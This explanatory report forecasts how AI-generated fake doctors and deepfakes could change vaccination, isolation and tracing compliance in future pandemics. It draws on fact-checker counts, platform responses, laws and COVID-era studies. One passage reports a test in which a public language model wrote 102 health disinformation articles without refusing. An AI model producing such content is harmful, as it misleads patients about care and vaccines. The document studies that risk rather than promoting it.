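# Forecasting the effect of synthetic media on public health compliance in future pandemics

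## What is being forecast and how the causal chain runs

Governments fight pandemics with medicines and advice, but early on they may have only advice, such as to keep a distance from others, stay home when ill, and tell contact tracers whom you have met. In *Public health and social measures during health emergencies*, the World Health Organization describes such measures as often the first, and sometimes the only, intervention available when an outbreak begins. They work only if enough people follow them for long enough, and what people read and watch affects whether they do.

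The WHO's *Infodemic* page defines an infodemic as an excess of information, including false and misleading information, during an outbreak. It lists confusion, risky behaviour, mistrust of health authorities and longer outbreaks among the results. Generative AI now lets malicious actors make personalised health misinformation at negligible cost, according to DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*. They also write that "AI influencers", accounts made up largely or entirely of generated material, already carry authoritative-sounding health messages to millions of users. The forecast is about how much such material would change what people do in the next pandemic.

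### Terms

Synthetic media means text, images, audio or video that AI has generated or substantially altered. NIST, the US standards agency, uses almost the same definition and adds that such content is not inherently harmful.

A synthetic expert is an AI-made doctor, scientist or official. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, distinguish impersonating a real clinician, which exploits that person's existing authority, from inventing one, whose authority comes from a title and a professional manner. A deepfake is synthetic audio or video that makes a real person appear to say or do something they did not, so an invented doctor is a synthetic expert but not a deepfake. An impersonated professor can publish a denial, but an invented doctor has to be exposed by someone else, such as a reporter who searches the medical register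 and finds no such name.

A synthetic expert can also tell the truth, for instance by reading out official advice. False content is usually called misinformation, which *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025) defines as information that is "demonstrably false or otherwise misleading, regardless of its source or intention". One of its examples is a *Chicago Tribune* headline about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. The headline was accurate, but it implied that the vaccine caused the death, which nobody had established. Flagged content is content that fact-checkers have marked false or misleading. Unflagged content, such as the *Tribune* headline, can also mislead.

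Compliance is how closely people follow public health advice. *Understanding Compliant Behavior During a Pandemic* borrows the term from medicine, where it means how closely a patient follows a doctor's advice.

### Three kinds of compliance

Vaccination takes one or two decisions and then protects people for some time without further effort. *Building Demand for Human Papillomavirus (HPV) Vaccination in India* sets out the WHO's four groups of factors that drive it: what people think and feel about the disease and the vaccine, social influences such as a health worker's recommendation, motivation, and practical issues such as cost and access. The first two shape motivation, and the practical issues decide whether motivation leads to vaccination. A fake doctor can influence all of these except the practical issues. The same review cites evidence, mostly from high-income countries, that making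 vaccination easy for willing people tends to raise uptake more than trying to change minds. If it is that hard to persuade people to accept a vaccine, it may also be hard to persuade them to refuse one, though dissuading them could well be easier.

Distancing and isolation have to be kept up day after day, and they cost people money. Smith, Potts and colleagues (2021), in *Adherence to the test, trace, and isolate system in the UK*, analysed 37 national surveys from March 2020 to January 2021. Of respondents with COVID-19 symptoms, 42.5% reported isolating for the full required period and 18% had requested a test. Only about half of all respondents could name the main symptoms. Non-compliance was more common among people who were in financial hardship, had a dependent child at home or worked in a key sector. People may fail to comply without being misinformed. For example, someone who would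 lose a week's pay by isolating may go to work while believing the advice. Low compliance also leaves fewer people whom synthetic media could dissuade from complying.

These are self-reports, and reported compliance varies by measure. In a Canadian survey, *Attitudes, behaviours and barriers to public health measures for COVID-19*, people were most likely to report staying home when sick and least likely to report using a contact-tracing app. Lapses also differ in how much harm they do. *Intention to adhere to test, trace, and isolate during the COVID‐19 pandemic* cites interviews in which people described leaving home during isolation to exercise outdoors, away from everyone else.

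The third kind is cooperation with tracing, treatment and safe burial, in which people must let officials into their family's affairs. Four in five of the British respondents said they would share details of their contacts, but the question was hypothetical. Claude, Underschultz and Hawkes (2019), in *Social resistance drives persistent transmission of Ebola virus disease*, surveyed 630 people in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo during an actual Ebola epidemic. Some 12% agreed that Ebola was a fabrication and did not exist there. About 15% said that if a relative fell ill or died they would do at least one of four things: keep the patient away from the treatment centre, hide them from the authorities, touch the body, or refuse the official burial team. Medical students recruited the respondents through their own social networks, so the percentages may not hold for the region as a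 whole.

Better information might not have changed the 15% much. *Misconceptions and Rumors about Ebola Virus Disease in Sub-Saharan Africa* cites research in the same country in which 89% of participants knew that dead bodies transmit Ebola, yet 8% would wash a relative's corpse and 10% would refuse a trained burial team. A nurse in one of Claude and colleagues' focus groups described bodies wrapped in a tarpaulin and families who never saw them to say goodbye. *Burial workers' perceptions of community resistance and support systems* notes that safe burials often upend tradition, which fuels misinformation. Some false beliefs in an Ebola outbreak are therefore a result of resistance as well as a cause of it.

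### The comparison

The quantity to forecast is a difference: compliance in a pandemic with cheap synthetic expert content, minus compliance in the same pandemic without it. The virus, the government, the vaccine and the human-made rumours are the same in both. If 70% of adults would get vaccinated without the synthetic content and 68% with it, the answer is minus two percentage points. A percentage point is the unit for the gap between two percentages. (The same fall is 2.9% of the original 70, which is why the two units need keeping apart.)

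No pandemic can be observed both with and without synthetic experts, so one side of the comparison is always an estimate. That estimate can easily understate how much false content would circulate without them. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that false content was already easy to produce and abundant, that a small group of people who wanted it consumed most of it, and that human attention is finite. On that view, new fakes mostly replace old falsehoods (displacement), so the difference between the two cases is small. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) returned to the question after the 2024 elections and concluded that the large effects many people had predicted from AI had not appeared.

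How far this applies to a pandemic is disputed. The 2023 argument depends partly on there being no unmet demand for misinformation. Most voters in an election already have loyalties, but at the start of an outbreak of a new disease, almost nobody knows anything about it and people want answers before scientists have them. A confident doctor with an answer may then attract people whose questions no existing falsehood answered. The 2023 paper also acknowledged that its evidence came mostly from wealthy democracies.

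The forecast concerns the harm that synthetic media adds, whereas estimates of the total harm from misinformation include harm that would occur without it. The Council of Canadian Academies' *Fault Lines* (2023) estimated that misinformation contributed to vaccine hesitancy in 2.35 million Canadians between March and November 2021. If people who thought COVID-19 was a hoax or exaggerated had not delayed or refused vaccination, there could have been 198,000 fewer cases and 2,800 fewer deaths by the end of that November. This estimate counts the effect of those beliefs regardless of who spread them, and in 2021 people spread nearly all of them without generative AI. Nearly all of the 2,800 deaths would therefore have occurred without cheap AI-generated experts. If such experts had raised the harm by 5%, they would have added about 140 deaths, and attributing all 2,800 to AI would overstate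 its effect twentyfold.

### One clip, link by link

The causal chain from synthetic media to additional infections has five stages: production, exposure, persuasion, behaviour and infection. Baydili and colleagues separate a similar set of outcomes in their review because an effect at one stage does not guarantee an effect at the next.

In this hypothetical example, a new respiratory virus is spreading in a country of 50 million adults, and regulators have just approved a vaccine. A man who sells supplements makes a forty-second video of "Dr Martin Hale", a lung specialist who does not exist. Hale stands in a hospital corridor and says he has stopped recommending the vaccine because of the heart problems he is seeing on his ward. The audience figures and effects that follow are also invented, to show the arithmetic.

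Producing synthetic media is the easy step in the causal chain. Baydili and colleagues describe a test in which researchers used a public language model to write 102 disinformation articles, totaling more than 17,000 words, in 65 minutes, and used other tools to make 20 realistic images in under two minutes. The supplement seller can make fifty versions of the Hale video in an afternoon, but forty-nine of them will get almost no viewers.

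The fiftieth video gets 2 million views. That is its exposure, but some people watch more than once, so suppose 1.2 million people have seen it. Half of them would otherwise have spent the time on another anti-vaccine video with a human in it. This is displacement, and it leaves 600,000 people who watched Hale but would not otherwise have spent that time on an anti-vaccine video.

Of those 600,000 people, 70% intended to get vaccinated before the video and 68% do afterwards, a drop of 12,000 people. Many more may have believed Hale, wholly or in part, and still plan to get vaccinated. Van der Linden and colleagues find that misinformation typically has very large effects on beliefs, considerably smaller effects on attitudes and small effects on intentions.

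Some of the 12,000 would never have got vaccinated anyway, and others will do so when an employer or a daughter insists. The intention-to-behaviour ratio is the share of a change in stated intention that becomes a change in behaviour. If the ratio is one half, Hale has prevented 6,000 vaccinations. Evidence on this link is thin because few studies of health misinformation measure real behaviour. Baydili and colleagues also found a marked shortage of evidence linking AI-made misinformation to lasting changes in behaviour.

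Six thousand people are 0.012% of the adult population, so Hale has lowered vaccination by 0.012 percentage points. The effect on infections depends on where those people live. If they are concentrated in a few towns where coverage was already low, they could keep an outbreak going, but if they are spread evenly, the effect is too small to notice. Epidemiologists measure spread with the effective reproduction number, Rt, which is the average number of people each infected person infects at a given time. When Rt is 0.9, 100 infected people infect 90, who infect 81, and the tenth round has about 35 new cases. When Rt is 1.1, the tenth round has about 260. Small losses of compliance therefore do the most damage when Rt is close to 1. Working out how compliance affects Rt requires a separate calculation.

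A hundred clips like Hale's would probably lower compliance by less than the 1.2 percentage points found by multiplying the effect of one clip. They would need 60 million additional viewers in a country with 50 million adults, so many people would see several. Van der Linden and colleagues report that repetition raises belief most in the first few exposures, which suggests that later clips add less.

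Hale would face different obstacles with a different script. If he said the illness was just a bad cold, he would discourage isolation, which the need for wages and childcare already prevents for many people. In an Ebola outbreak, a video claiming that treatment centres kill their patients might start new chains of infection even if it convinced only a handful of families.

### Two side routes

A week later a newspaper finds that Hale does not exist. Some viewers go back to their original plans. Others conclude that doctors in videos are fake, and when a real lung specialist appears on the health ministry's channel they scroll past her. People who only heard about Hale may do the same. Anyone who dislikes the specialist's advice can now dismiss her video as fake, an advantage called the liar's dividend.

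Trust in genuine advice affects every kind of compliance. WHO's *Working together to tackle the infodemic* (2020) states that the more people trust health authorities, the more they comply. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) cites research from the first months of COVID-19 suggesting that people who felt disinformed complied less with the guidelines. Malkoç (2026), in *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation*, proposes a four-stage cascade that starts with fluent medical language and ends with a general erosion of trust, but notes that the framework is still untested. Simon, Altay and Mercier doubt that the technology makes much difference here, since people dismissed authentic recordings as fake before generative AI existed. Suspicion also gives some protection, because a viewer who distrusts every doctor on a screen distrusts the fake ones too.

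The other side route pushes compliance up. Health agencies can use the same tools, and DeVerna and colleagues expect this to help them reach people, in their own languages, whom a single generic advisory misses. *Artificial Intelligence Physician Avatars for Patient Education* reports a pilot of a benign use of the technology. The ministry could answer Hale the same day in a dozen languages, but DeVerna and colleagues point out that no agency can review millions of variants, so small errors would spread too.

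Put together, the change in compliance, in percentage points, is roughly

change = − (r × p × b) − t + g

where r is the share of the population that sees synthetic content it would not otherwise have replaced with something similar, p is the fall in intention among those people in percentage points, b is the intention-to-behaviour ratio, t is the loss through distrust and g is the gain from the agencies' own use. For Hale, r is 1.2%, p is 2 and b is 0.5, which gives the 0.012 again. The sum treats the routes as independent, which they are not quite, and nothing in it fixes the sign of the answer in advance.

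### What kind of evidence fills in the numbers

The best evidence for p comes from randomized experiments. Researchers randomly assign people to see some content or not, so in a large sample, a later difference between the groups is probably due to the content. In one trial that van der Linden and colleagues cite, people in Britain and the United States saw five social media posts containing misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines, and slightly fewer of them then said they would "definitely" get vaccinated. These experiments are limited because participants are shown posts they might scroll past in a feed, and their questionnaire answers record only what they intend to do.

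In a natural experiment, an outside event exposes some people to misinformation and not others, for reasons that have little to do with their own views. This lets researchers study real behaviour. An Italian study, for example, found that media coverage of the false link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine reduced childhood immunisation. However, the two groups may have differed in some other way. A plain correlation is weaker evidence, because people who already distrust vaccines seek out content that agrees with them. Van der Linden and colleagues even cite a meta-analysis in which people's behaviour during the pandemic predicted their later belief in conspiracy theories.

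Experiments measure attitudes on different scales, so researchers often convert their results into a standardized effect size, d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual answers spread). For example, if willingness to vaccinate is scored from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 30, and the group that saw misinformation averages 3 points lower than the group that didn't, d is 0.1 in size, half the 0.2 that is conventionally considered small.

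The percentage-point change produced by a given d depends on the starting level. If willingness follows a bell curve and people above some threshold get vaccinated, a downward shift of 0.1 lowers vaccination from 70% to about 66%. Starting from 95%, the same shift lowers it by only about one point, because few people are close enough to the threshold to cross it.

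## How much synthetic expert content exists and how many people see it

Production and exposure, the first two links in the chain, determine r, the share of people who see synthetic content in addition to the similar content they would have watched anyway. Production is now so easy that it is hardly a constraint. Exposure is harder to measure because the platforms hold the viewing data, and outsiders have to rely on what an account's public page shows.

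### Making a synthetic doctor

In 2021, *Strategies to counter disinformation for healthcare practitioners and policymakers* reported that a convincing deepfake still required professional visual-effects designers and actors, and that nobody had yet targeted the medical community with one. By September 2026, a few seconds of footage were enough to copy a doctor's face and voice, according to Medical Economics (2026).

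Fake videos of doctors can be made from recordings of their public talks. *Revealed* (2025), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes the case of David Taylor-Robinson, a children's public health doctor at the University of Liverpool. He had spoken at a conference about the health gap between the north and south of England. Someone altered the recording so that he appeared to talk about "thermometer leg", supposedly a symptom of the menopause, and recommend a probiotic. The same TikTok account carried eight videos of Duncan Selbie, the former head of Public Health England, apparently made from a talk at the same conference. A friend told Taylor-Robinson that his own wife had almost believed the fake until their daughter said it was obviously false.

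A video of an invented doctor can be made without any footage. In the usual method, which The Next Web's *AI-generated 'doctors' peddling fake cures on TikTok are a 'huge danger'* describes, an avatar from an off-the-shelf tool lip-syncs a script that mixes plausible wellness tips, old myths and a sales pitch. A chatbot may refuse to write health disinformation, but the public model in the test that Baydili and colleagues describe did not, and most of the scripts in these videos are milder than the articles it wrote.

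The Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, in *From WellnessMaddie to Seu Augusto and Monk Chen* (2026), examined 250 Instagram accounts that use AI characters to give health advice. They had published more than 45,600 posts, about 180 each, and 76.8% of the accounts were created in the first half of 2026. This volume suggests that the posts are cheap to make, since commission on $40 tubs of powder would not pay for a film crew to produce so many. Full Fact also found a blog explaining how to earn money from deepfake supplement videos, with links to guides on choosing people to impersonate, copying their voices, writing scripts in several languages and getting past the platforms' detection.

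Physician deepfakes vary enough that Athni devoted an article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* to them, *Classifying Physician Deepfakes* (2026). Whose authority a fake borrows matters most for a forecast. Scammers in Taiwan impersonate prominent real doctors in advertisements, including the superintendent of Taipei Veterans General Hospital. The Taiwan FactCheck Center's *Doctors Impersonated, Patients Misled* reports that scammers there had stolen doctors' names and photographs for years, so AI improved an existing fraud.

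Only 25 of the 250 Instagram characters that Maldita.es examined presented themselves as health professionals or could easily pass for one. Maldita.es sorted the 250 into 94 "holistic" experts, 82 monks, healers and other bearers of ancestral wisdom, 61 wise old farmers and grandmothers, and 13 nuns, preachers and Amish people. A psychologist told Maldita.es that people who distrust conventional medicine may find a grandparent more convincing than a clinician, but a grandparent is not a synthetic expert, so the Instagram count is closer to 25 than to 250.

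### What investigators have counted

The largest numbers come from investigators who collect accounts. For *AI-generated Doctors are Selling you Unauthorised Products on Instagram* (2026), Maldita.es started with AI health profiles that appeared in the Instagram feed and searched those accounts' followers for more. To confirm that AI had made the content, the reporters looked for visible labels, errors such as impossible limbs, and SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's tools add to what they generate. On 20 and 21 July 2026, the 250 accounts had a combined 53.7 million followers, and they posted in at least seven languages. The 25 apparent health professionals among them had 3.6 million followers and 397 million views. In one video with more than 49 million views, a "Dr Huang" claims to dissolve kidney stones in three days with coconut water, olive oil and lemon juice.

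In September, Maldita.es' *From Doctors to Healers* (2026) identified another 232 Facebook profiles and pages in English and Spanish, with 81.5 million followers. Only 37 claimed to be doctors in their profiles, although 36.2% posted videos of AI characters posing as doctors. The 81.5 million followers therefore belong to a mixed group of accounts, most of them healer and grandparent personas.

Smaller collections confirm that such accounts are easy to find. Fact-checkers at Science Feedback found 18 synthetic-doctor accounts within a few hours by searching TikTok for "doctor advice" and following the platform's account suggestions (*Beware of AI-generated doctors giving health advice on social media*). Most had several hundred thousand followers. In January 2026, the investigative outlet Indicator reported more than two dozen accounts with 8.5 million followers or subscribers across five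 platforms (*AI generated doctors are dispensing dubious health advice*).

Starting from Taylor-Robinson's case, Full Fact searched for links to Wellness Nest, the American supplement company whose products the fake professor recommended. It found apparent deepfakes on TikTok, Facebook, Instagram, X and YouTube. The law firm CMS later wrote in *Deepfake 'doctors'* (2026) that Full Fact had discovered "hundreds" of videos, but Full Fact's article doesn't give that figure or any total.

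Investigators who go from one fake doctor to the next can find many of them without learning what fraction of health content they make up, so these collections give only a minimum count. Follower totals are a poor measure of how many people the accounts reach, because one person can follow twenty of them. The Instagram and Facebook totals can't be added together for the same reason. Views are a better measure, but they can count the same person more than once. If the average viewer of the 25 Instagram "doctors" watched ten of their videos, the 397 million views would come from about 40 million people, mostly within a year, since 96% of the accounts were less than a year old.

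Estimating the share of videos that are synthetic requires a fixed list of videos, chosen before anyone knows which ones are synthetic. Hallam, a British digital marketing agency, compiled such a list for *1 in 5 top TikTok videos in life impacting industries*. It opened a new TikTok account to reduce the influence of viewing history, then collected the top videos for 25 search terms about health, money, education, careers and public information. Reviewers manually checked the 1,198 videos and saw signs of AI in 235 (19.6%).

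The widely reported figure of 40% for health is the average of five searches with very different results: 84% for "health tips", 44% for "fitness", 28% for "doctor advice", 24% for "nutrition tips" and 18% for "mental health tips". Hallam counted any sign of AI, including a synthetic voice or AI-generated music, so a video of a real nurse with an AI soundtrack would count. Even the 28% for "doctor advice" is therefore probably too high as a measure of fake doctors. Hallam also gives no error rate for its reviewers.

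TikTok rejected the study. The Next Web quotes the company as saying the findings came "from a marketing agency with commercial interests" and did not accurately reflect the platform. The first point is fair, since Hallam advises brands on how to behave on TikTok, but the quoted reply gives no competing figure.

The most useful count comes from South Korea, because it is based on views and separates fake experts from other uses of AI. Kim (2026), in *할머니, 건강 유튜브 봐요?* ("Grandma, do you watch health videos on YouTube?"), reported data that the Korea Health Promotion Institute, a public agency, gave to the legislator Park Yong-gap. The institute examined the 100 most-viewed YouTube videos on older people's health from April 2026. Of these, 42 involved AI, and 24 of those featured fake doctors or other fake experts. Real experts appeared in six.

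Kapwing, a company that sells video-editing software, reviewed more than 10,000 TikTok videos and classed 33.8% of those in the health category as AI-made, according to Analytics Insight's *TikTok beats YouTube in AI slop race reveals survey report*.

In three counts, from two platforms and at least two languages, roughly 34% to 42% of prominent health videos used AI. The counts used different methods, and two came from companies with a commercial interest, but all three seem unlikely to be far wrong in the same direction. The share of fake experts is lower, and the estimate rests mainly on the Korean figure of 24%. That list covered a subject that these accounts target heavily. A search for a new virus might return different results, because broadcasters and health ministries post a lot during an outbreak.

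### What the accounts want

Most of the 250 Instagram accounts that Maldita.es examined were trying to sell something. It found that 56.4% sent people to supplements, mainly on Amazon, and 30.8% to books or PDFs of recipes and advice, while 12% had no links. The reporters think many of the sellers earn affiliate commission, a payment for each sale made through their link. Wellness Nest runs such a scheme but told Full Fact that the accounts posting deepfakes were "100% unaffiliated" with it.

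Some sellers also pay for advertisements to reach people. EMARKETER's *AI doctor fakes and phony wellness influencers fuel health scam ads* summarises a *New York Times* investigation that found hundreds of advertisements with AI doctors and fake wellness influencers, often aimed at older women. One buyer with an autoimmune condition discovered that some of the pills she bought were contaminated, and said her health had worsened while she took them.

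Other accounts make money from the audience itself. Most of the 18 that Science Feedback found sold nothing openly. TikTok's Creator Rewards Program pays for videos longer than a minute if the account has at least 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in the past 30 days, and several of the fake doctors had far more followers than that. An owner can also sell the account. In AAP FactCheck's *AI doctors targeting Australians on Facebook*, a cyber fraud investigator gave the same explanation for health pages that post advice without selling a product.

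Nobody has counted how many of these accounts oppose public health measures. Maldita.es sorted the Instagram accounts it studied by character and product, and Hallam looked only for signs of AI. The examples that investigators quote suggest that the share is small, since most concern migraines, back fat, kidney stones, earwax and moles. The clear exception is in Maldita.es' Facebook investigation, where the false claims included the claim that mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 cause "turbo cancers", which is not a recognized medical term.

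Several accounts discourage people from seeking care, which is also non-compliance. In a video with 3.1 million views, "Felipe Nutrition", whose Instagram profile begins with the word "cardiology", tells viewers that a drink of cinnamon, vinegar, lemon and turmeric can spare them the cost of insulin or metformin, the standard drugs for diabetes.

A pandemic would give these sellers a new market that they could enter quickly. "Doctor Salori" already markets a bee product for "immunity" to more than 700,000 followers. "Dr John Valentine", who has 1.3 million followers according to Indicator, says that soaking your feet in hydrogen peroxide resets the immune system overnight. Either could be presented as a pandemic remedy by changing the opening line of the pitch. The accounts can also change identity easily. According to Maldita.es, the account now called "Dr Marlon Campbell" first showed a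 lemon in a white coat, then a doctor with Asian features, then a Black American doctor, and changed its name three times between January and July 2026.

Someone selling an immunity powder doesn't have to attack vaccines. A customer who trusts the powder may skip the vaccine, or go to work with a cough, without hearing any criticism of official advice. Attacking the vaccine might sell more powder, but it attracts moderators and could get the seller's account removed. The more likely result is a large increase in videos that offer a substitute for official advice and a smaller increase in videos that oppose it. This forecast could be wrong if someone with a political motive bought the accounts. Science Feedback warns that buyers can use large followings for scams or influence operations, and an audience that already takes health advice from a fake doctor would suit an anti-vaccine campaign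 well. The hantavirus and Ebola outbreaks of 2026 were a first, small test of how these operators behave.

### Whether more supply means more exposure

If attention is limited, as Simon, Altay and Mercier argue, a flood of fake doctors would mostly compete with existing quacks and with one another. Some of the evidence fits. Maldita.es found 23 accounts selling the same book, and one of the Italian grandfather characters it identified, "Ernesto Salute", had 271 followers. Viewers also do not seem to want synthetic content in particular. In Hallam's sample, AI videos averaged fewer likes than other videos (44,500 against 69,400) and fewer comments (496 against 791), but slightly more shares (7,856 against 7,221).

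The argument is weaker where people do not choose what they see. Several of the Instagram "doctors" had more than 200 times as many views as followers, according to Maldita.es, so most of their audience probably came through recommendations. When Kapwing opened a new TikTok account, with no viewing history to shape its recommendations, 294 of the first 500 videos in the feed were AI-generated. Search can also show AI content to people who did not ask for it, such as someone who types "health tips". In Hallam's test, 84% of the top answers showed signs of AI. Paid advertisements also reach people who have no interest in misinformation.

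Coordinated accounts could increase exposure further. In *Prompt, Upload, Repeat*, the European non-profit AI Forensics describes 354 TikTok accounts that post AI content in bulk. It followed them for one month and linked them to more than 43,000 posts and 4.5 billion views, an average of about 105,000 views per post. Some of the posts gave fake medical advice, while others contained false news or sexualised images. An operator with dozens of accounts can try many versions of a clip and keep the ones that the recommendation system promotes, so the low success rate of any single clip matters less.

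It is unclear how coordinated the fake doctor accounts are. Maldita.es' *The coordinated network of 250 AI slop accounts on Instagram* (2026) points to profile descriptions with the same structure and the same goal of selling supplements and books. Indicator's reporters, quoted by Science Feedback, caution that these operators often copy one another's scripts or whole videos, so similar accounts may have different owners.

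Both sides could be right about their own evidence, because demand for anti-vaccine material may be limited and already met even as AI takes over the much larger space of ordinary health content. The effect on compliance depends on which videos the synthetic ones displace.

Suppose a woman sees 100 health clips a week during a pandemic. Without synthetic experts, 10 of the clips discourage compliance, 20 support it (from real doctors and health agencies, say) and 70 are about other topics, such as recipes and back pain. Now suppose clips with synthetic experts replace 24 of the 100, the number in the Korean list. Six of the 24 discourage compliance, and the other 18 sell remedies for other conditions. All the numbers except the 24 are invented.

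| What the 24 synthetic clips replace | Discourage compliance | Support compliance | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No synthetic clips | 10 | 20 | 70 |
| Clips of the same kind | 10 | 20 | 70 |
| All kinds in proportion | 13.6 | 15.2 | 71.2 |
| Real doctors first, for the six discouraging clips | 16 | 14 | 70 |

If each synthetic clip replaces a human-made clip with the same message, as the limited-attention argument implies, she sees the same messages that week from different speakers. If the 24 synthetic clips replace all kinds of clips in proportion, human-made discouraging clips fall from 10 to 7.6, and the six synthetic ones bring the total to 13.6, an increase of 3.6. If those six replace clips from real doctors, she sees six more discouraging clips.

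In the proportional case, she also loses 4.8 of her 20 supportive clips, nearly a quarter, a loss that the r × p × b formula leaves out. Synthetic clips that don't mention the vaccine, such as an AI grandmother talking only about cabbage leaves, can therefore lower compliance slightly by replacing clips in which a nurse would have explained the vaccine.

The effect depends as much on the share of synthetic clips that discourage compliance as on their number. Far fewer than six in 24 of these clips now seem to oppose public health advice. If only one in 24 does, proportional displacement leaves her with 8.6 discouraging clips, fewer than the original 10, because the supplement sellers' clips displace those of anti-vaccine campaigners along with everyone else's. Under proportional displacement, synthetic experts increase the discouraging total only if more than a tenth of their clips discourage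 compliance, since a tenth of her original clips already did.

Nobody has measured which row is closest to the truth. The Korean list has 24 fake experts and six real ones, but without a comparable list from before generative AI, we can't tell whether the fakes took those places from real doctors or whether real doctors never had them. Her total may also rise above 100, because people look for more health information when they are frightened. If she watches 110 clips, some of the additional ten may be synthetic without replacing anything.

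### What platforms and laws do about reach

Platforms remove a lot of content, but often late. When the University of Liverpool reported the fake Taylor-Robinson videos, TikTok at first found no violation. After he and his children complained, it agreed that the videos broke its rules and restricted their visibility, but left them up. It banned the account only after Full Fact wrote to the company on 24 September 2025, more than six weeks after a colleague had alerted Taylor-Robinson to the videos. By then the "thermometer leg" clip had more than 365,000 views. TikTok blamed a moderation error.

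TikTok also told Science Feedback that in the third quarter of 2025 it removed 99.3% of violating content before anyone reported it. That percentage covers only the content that TikTok removed, so it doesn't show how much violating content TikTok missed.

Removing one fake-doctor account does little to stop the others. Polish media and influencers got one such profile taken down at the start of 2026, but the Pravda Association's *Fake Doctors* (2026) found others from a multilingual network still selling shilajit, a Himalayan resin, to new audiences. Similarly, an investigation summarised by the Social Science Research Council found that Facebook and Google mostly remove individual health advertisements and rarely ban the advertisers.

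The Korean case shows that platforms can act under pressure. Kim reports that after Park raised the matter, Google Korea reviewed 100 videos on 51 channels. It closed 10 channels, deleted 31 videos, added missing AI labels to 13 and stopped 10 from earning money. The videos dated from April and the report from October, a gap long enough for an epidemic wave to rise and fall.

Payment rules may work better than removal against people who post for money. TikTok limits its rewards programme to creators in eight countries, though a Maldita.es investigation cited by Science Feedback found that users can fake their location. But a seller who earns commission on Amazon loses nothing when a platform stops paying for views.

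Provenance standards are meant to show where media came from. Google's SynthID puts a watermark in the image or sound itself, while the C2PA standard attaches a signed record of a file's origin, which is lost when someone screen-records the file. Reporters at Maldita.es could detect Google's watermark by asking Gemini, so the platforms could presumably check for it in bulk. AI Forensics found that TikTok had labelled less than 1.38% of the content from the 354 accounts it studied. Labelled videos can still spread widely. Many of the Instagram posts carried Meta's AI label or a statement that they were synthetic, including an ear-cleaning video with 6.5 million views, and commenters still thanked the doctor.

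Many of the available laws protect the person whose face a faker has copied. In Britain, a doctor in Taylor-Robinson's position can claim for breach of privacy, false endorsement or defamation, according to CMS. In the United States, the American Medical Association's *Deepfake "doctors" are a problem* proposes seven principles for protecting physicians' identities, which have no legal force. They would require a doctor's informed consent before anyone used their likeness, and would prohibit AI content that falsely conveys a doctor's endorsement and is likely to mislead a reasonable patient. Even if legislators adopted the principles in full, the consent rule would not cover "Dr Martin Hale", the invented lung specialist, because he is not a copy of a real physician.

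State law in the US is uneven. *Doctors' growing AI deepfakes problem* (Axios, 2026) reported that, as of May 2026, California had a disclosure rule for advertisements and was considering a ban, and Pennsylvania had also taken action. *American Medical Association Shares Framework to Address the Escalating Risk* (Narang, 2026) describes other state laws on chatbots that pose as clinicians. A ban on these chatbots does not necessarily cover videos of fake doctors, though both may mislead the same patient.

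European law is broader. Spain punishes people who publicly claim to be doctors without the qualification, whether they invent a doctor or impersonate a real one, and it bans using testimonials from health professionals to advertise health products. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, including Instagram, to reduce systemic risks such as the spread of illegal content and harm to public health. In late 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the act, partly because X's paid blue badges misled users about who had been verified. Three of the 25 Instagram "doctors" had Meta's blue badge. Meta told Maldita.es in August 2026 that it was investigating the accounts and had acted against some of them.

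The EU's AI Act requires disclosure of deepfakes. Its definition covers content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events, so it is debatable whether an invented doctor counts.

Most of these rules apply only to content that sells something, uses a real person's face without permission or claims a false medical title. An AI-generated grandmother character that sells nothing and tells its followers to let the virus run its course breaks few of them. The platforms' own policies on health misinformation would be the main limit on how many people see it.

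## What COVID-era misinformation did to vaccination and distancing

Nearly all the evidence on how false health content changes behaviour comes from COVID-19, when people wrote and spread the falsehoods with little help from generative AI. That evidence provides values for p, the fall in intention among people who see such content, and b, the share of that fall that carries over into behaviour. Both are hard to measure, and careful researchers' estimates of the effect on vaccination range from zero to several percentage points.

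### Counting posts

Early in the pandemic, researchers mostly measured how much people posted about the virus. In *The COVID-19 social media infodemic*, Cinelli, Quattrociocchi and colleagues (2020) collected 1.3 million posts and 7.5 million comments made between 1 January and 14 February 2020 on Twitter, Instagram, YouTube, Reddit and Gab, a lightly moderated network with a far-right user base. They treated each person who began posting about the virus as a new "infection" and fitted epidemic models to the growth. On all five platforms, each poster led on average to more than one new poster, so the number of people posting was growing as cases do in an outbreak.

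The posts covered every kind of talk, including prayers and arguments about grounded flights. Within each platform, links to questionable news outlets grew at the same pace as links to reliable ones, but the reactions they drew differed. On YouTube, a post linking to a questionable outlet drew about a third as many reactions as one linking to a reliable outlet. On Twitter the two drew about the same number, and on Gab the questionable post drew nearly four times as many.

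In *Assessing the risks of "infodemics" in response to COVID-19 epidemics*, Gallotti, Valle and colleagues (2020) tried to estimate exposure to unreliable sources on Twitter. They calculated an Infodemic Risk Index from 112 million tweets in 64 languages, sent between late January and 10 March 2020. They added up the follower counts for all tweets linking to unreliable sources, then divided by the total for tweets linking to either reliable or unreliable sources. If unreliable links could have reached 2 million followers and reliable links 8 million, the index is 0.2. Across 178 countries, the index tended to fall as cases rose. It dropped sharply in Italy when officials reported the first local infections, but barely changed in the United States.

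Neither team measured how people behaved as a result, and there are several reasons not to infer harm from the volume of misinformation. Follower counts give a tweet's potential audience, but many followers never see it. Gallotti and colleagues could classify only about half the links and had to leave out the rest, including YouTube videos. They also rated outlets rather than articles, so a misleading headline in a respectable newspaper would normally count as reliable news.

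The volume of misinformation also rises and falls with the epidemic. In *Characterizing the COVID-19 Infodemic on Chinese Social Media*, Zhang, Pian and colleagues (2021) found a correlation of 0.672 between the daily number of misinformation-related posts and the daily number of new cases (1 would be a perfect positive correlation). People post about a disease when it is spreading near them, so a region with more false posts will often have more cases, even if the posts change nobody's behaviour.

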